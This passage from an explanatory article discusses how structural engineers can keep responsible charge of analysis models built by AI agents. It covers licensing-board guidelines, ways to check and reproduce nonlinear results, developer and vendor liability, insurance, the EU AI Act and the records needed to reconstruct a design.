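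The guidelines also tell engineers not to use AI on a project in which they lack established competence through education and experience. Tara Hoke, ASCE's general counsel, warns that overreliance on AI could tempt engineers to work beyond their competence. Her example is Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. In one internal test, it suggested a drug linked to severe bleeding for a hypothetical patient with a history of it. Hoke notes that there are no reports of harm to patients, and credits doctors who weighed the advice against their own judgement. An engineer who had never done a nonlinear analysis would lack the judgement to check one that an agent produced.

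Engineers have to keep detailed records of the inputs and outputs, the processing methods, their assessments of the AI tools, and the validation procedures. These records should be good enough to support the engineer's claim of responsible charge.

### What would it mean to reproduce a nonlinear model?

An engineer can reproduce the overhang beam's reactions with two lines of arithmetic, but nobody can reproduce the results of a nonlinear model of a tall building by hand. The building's stiffness changes as members yield, so the solver has to apply the load in thousands of small steps and search for equilibrium at each one. The North Carolina guidelines don't define "reproducing", and the word could mean at least three things here.

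| Meaning | What the engineer does | Would it expose a wrongly pinned column base? |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the script | Runs the saved input in the solver, without the agent | No |
| Rebuild the model | Builds a second model from the original brief | Yes |
| Bound the answer | Calculates limits on the main results by hand | Yes, if the base affects those limits |

Rerunning the script arguably satisfies the literal wording, because OpenSees is not an AI program. If the office has kept the solver version, the settings and any earthquake records, a rerun also confirms that the reported numbers came from the saved file. But it repeats every mistake in the script. Asking the agent for a new model would not satisfy the wording, because the agent is an AI program.

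The guidelines only require engineers to be *capable* of rebuilding the model. An engineer could demonstrate this by building one representative storey or a simplified linear version and comparing it with the agent's model. Rebuilding the whole model gives the strongest evidence, but it could take days or weeks for a large nonlinear structure, and engineers who had to do this every time would have little reason to use an agent.

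Hand limits can be surprisingly informative even for nonlinear behaviour. Take a frame with two columns 4 m high, fixed at their bases and rigidly joined to a beam at the top. Suppose that each member can resist a bending moment of 200 kNm, after which it turns like a hinge without getting any stronger. Under a sideways force H at beam level, the frame collapses when hinges have formed at the top and bottom of both columns. If the columns then lean by a small extra angle θ, the work done by the force equals the work absorbed by the four hinges:

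H × 4 m × θ = 4 × 200 kNm × θ, so H = 200 kN.

A nonlinear model of this frame should level off near 200 kN. If the agent had pinned the column bases, only the two hinges at the top would absorb work, and the model would level off at 100 kN. The calculation ignores the strength that steel gains after yielding and the effect of the building's weight as it leans, so the model's result should differ slightly. The calculation also can't predict how far the frame will sway in an earthquake, which is often the result the designer needs.

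A reasonable reading of the guidelines combines all three. The engineer always reruns the saved input, calculates limits by hand for the results that govern the design, and has enough skill to rebuild the model if the results fall outside those limits. An engineer who could only rerun the input would meet the literal wording, but would hardly have the "full professional knowledge and control over all aspects of the work" that the guidelines also expect.

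### Is approving the output enough?

Suppose an agent receives an architect's drawings, chooses the supports and loads, runs the analysis and produces a finished calculation package. An engineer then reads the package and seals it. By NSPE's definition, this engineer was not in responsible charge, because they were involved only after the work was finished. Under North Carolina's guidelines, the engineer should likewise have authority over "both the work in progress and the final work product" and exercise it throughout the development of the work.

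But there are serious arguments for a looser test. Engineers already seal results from programs, such as OpenSees, whose internal steps they never supervise. The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as a tool like any other software. It advises engineers to check that the outputs are complete, accurate and consistent with accepted principles. The board decided that its existing rules were adequate and did not ask engineers to be involved while the AI is working.

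Supporters of that view could add that involvement doesn't guarantee a good check. An engineer who attends every design meeting might never add up the reactions, while one who arrives at the end might build an independent model and find the error. The second engineer serves the public better. An agent that finishes a plane frame analysis in two or three minutes also leaves little "work in progress" to supervise.

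NSPE's own ethics case gives this view some support. Engineer A was similarly involved at the start of both documents, writing prompts for the report and entering information for the plans. The main difference was how thoroughly Engineer A reviewed the output. But the report mostly summarised published facts, whereas the plans contained design decisions, and the board might not have accepted the same kind of review for the plans, however thorough.

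The comparison with ordinary software is imperfect because an agent sometimes decides where a beam's supports are, whereas OpenSees doesn't. This is an engineering decision even if it takes only one line of code. NSPE allows such decisions to come from the engineer or from "others" under the engineer's direction and control, presumably meaning people, such as junior engineers, who can explain their choices and answer for them. If an agent chose a support and no engineer considered the choice, nobody with a licence made that decision.

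The bridge collapse in Miami and the studies of automation bias suggest that late review is also a weak safeguard in practice. An engineer who first sees a structure as a set of finished, believable results can easily miss what was left out.

The stricter test therefore seems right for engineering decisions, but it need not cover every line of code. The engineer has to decide, or knowingly accept, the supports, loads, materials and type of analysis, but doesn't have to watch the agent number the nodes. For the overhang beam, an engineer who specifies the pin and roller, confirms the agent's list of assumptions, inspects the model and checks the 40 kNm moment by hand has directed the work from beginning to end. An engineer who simply signs a report with a 7.52 kN reaction at the free end has not directed it, even if the agent did the same work in both cases.

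An engineer can be involved in this way even when the agent works fast, because the agent can stop after it writes the intermediate file and wait for the engineer's approval before it runs the solver. If an office produces so many models that its engineers can't look at each one at that stage, it will have trouble showing that anyone was in responsible charge of them.

### The developer's share

NSPE wants the people who build AI systems to share the responsibility. Its *Position Statement No. 03-1774* (2023) covered people who design, develop or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety. In the current version, NSPE adds people who deploy such systems and says that all of them should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. It also calls for rigorous testing, continuous monitoring, and upgrades that meet the same standard of care as the first release. An office that replaced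 the language model inside its agent would therefore have to test the agent again.

This proposal would be difficult to apply because at least three groups contribute to an agent's result: the company that trained the language model, the developers of the solver, and whoever wrote the prompts and tools that connect the two. The first may have trained a general-purpose model and never intended it for structural design. Licensing makes most sense for the people who turn the model into an engineering product, since they choose the modelling rules and the checks. In many offices, those people will already be engineers.

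For now, an engineering firm may have little chance of recovering its losses from a software vendor, because software licences commonly limit the vendor's liability and leave the user to check the results. A firm that buys an agent should find out before it signs whether the vendor accepts any liability for wrong models, and up to what amount. The contract only determines who pays, so it can't transfer the engineer's duty under the licensing rules to the vendor.

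A client or an injured person may also sue for negligence. In common-law countries such as the United States, they generally have to show that the engineer fell below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent engineer would have done in the same circumstances, and that this caused the loss. A wrong result is therefore not enough to prove negligence. An engineer who relied on the agent's own tests could still have a weak defense, because the claimant could cite NCEES's call for independent checks as evidence of competent practice, even in a state that has not made it a rule.

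*Leading Through AI Risk* (ACEC Research Institute, 2026), a study of risks to engineering firms, draws on interviews with 21 people, including firm leaders, clients, technology vendors, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. Every group held that engineers remain responsible for the quality of the work they deliver. The institute chose the participants deliberately and does not present their agreement as representative of the industry. Their views also do not determine how a court would divide a loss between a firm and a vendor.

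A firm's insurance may not cover everything for which the firm is liable. The firm should ask its insurer in writing whether its professional liability policy covers designs based on agent-written models, and whether the policy has any exclusion for AI. A firm that lets other companies use its agent should also ask whether the insurer regards this as engineering or as selling software.

### Does the EU AI Act apply?

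The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires measures such as risk management, logging and human oversight for "high-risk" AI systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products, such as lifts and machinery. They also include AI for specific listed uses, such as safety components in the operation of road traffic and of water, gas and electricity supplies.

An agent that calculates beam reactions during design seems to fall outside both groups, since it is not part of a finished lift or a working water network. An agent that answers an engineer's questions about a planned water network is probably not high-risk, but one that controls safety equipment in the working network might be.

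Under the Act as passed in 2024, most of the duties on listed uses were to start in August 2026, and those on regulated products in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. A developer whose agent might be high-risk should check the dates in the current text of the Act.

### Records that would let an investigator reconstruct a result

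If a structure cracks or collapses years later, the office may no longer have access to the same language model. Even if it does, the model may write a different script from the same prompt. The office therefore has to save what the agent actually produced. North Carolina's list of records is a good starting point, but an investigator would need more detail:

- the original brief, every later change to it, and the source of each input value
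- the name and version of the language model, the full prompt, and the tools and settings of the agent
- the complete log of the run, including the agent's questions, the user's answers and any error messages
- the intermediate file, the final solver input, and the version of the solver and its section catalogue
- the raw solver output, as well as the agent's summary of it
- every test, including failed ones, with its expected value, its tolerance and the reason for any change
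- the engineer's own calculations, with the date and the results they cover
- the name of each person who approved the model, the date, and exactly which version they approved

A cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, can identify the version that the engineer approved. Any change to the file changes the hash. If the approval includes the hash of the solver input, an investigator can tell whether the design used that input.

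Suppose the left end of the overhang beam lifts off its support because the designer left out the anchor. If the brief shows two supports and the approved solver input shows three, the agent added one and the engineer missed it. If the approved input shows two and a later version shows three, someone changed the model after approval. If the brief shows three, the agent followed its instructions and the mistake came earlier. The final calculation report might look the same in all three cases, so an office that kept only the report could not show which had happened.
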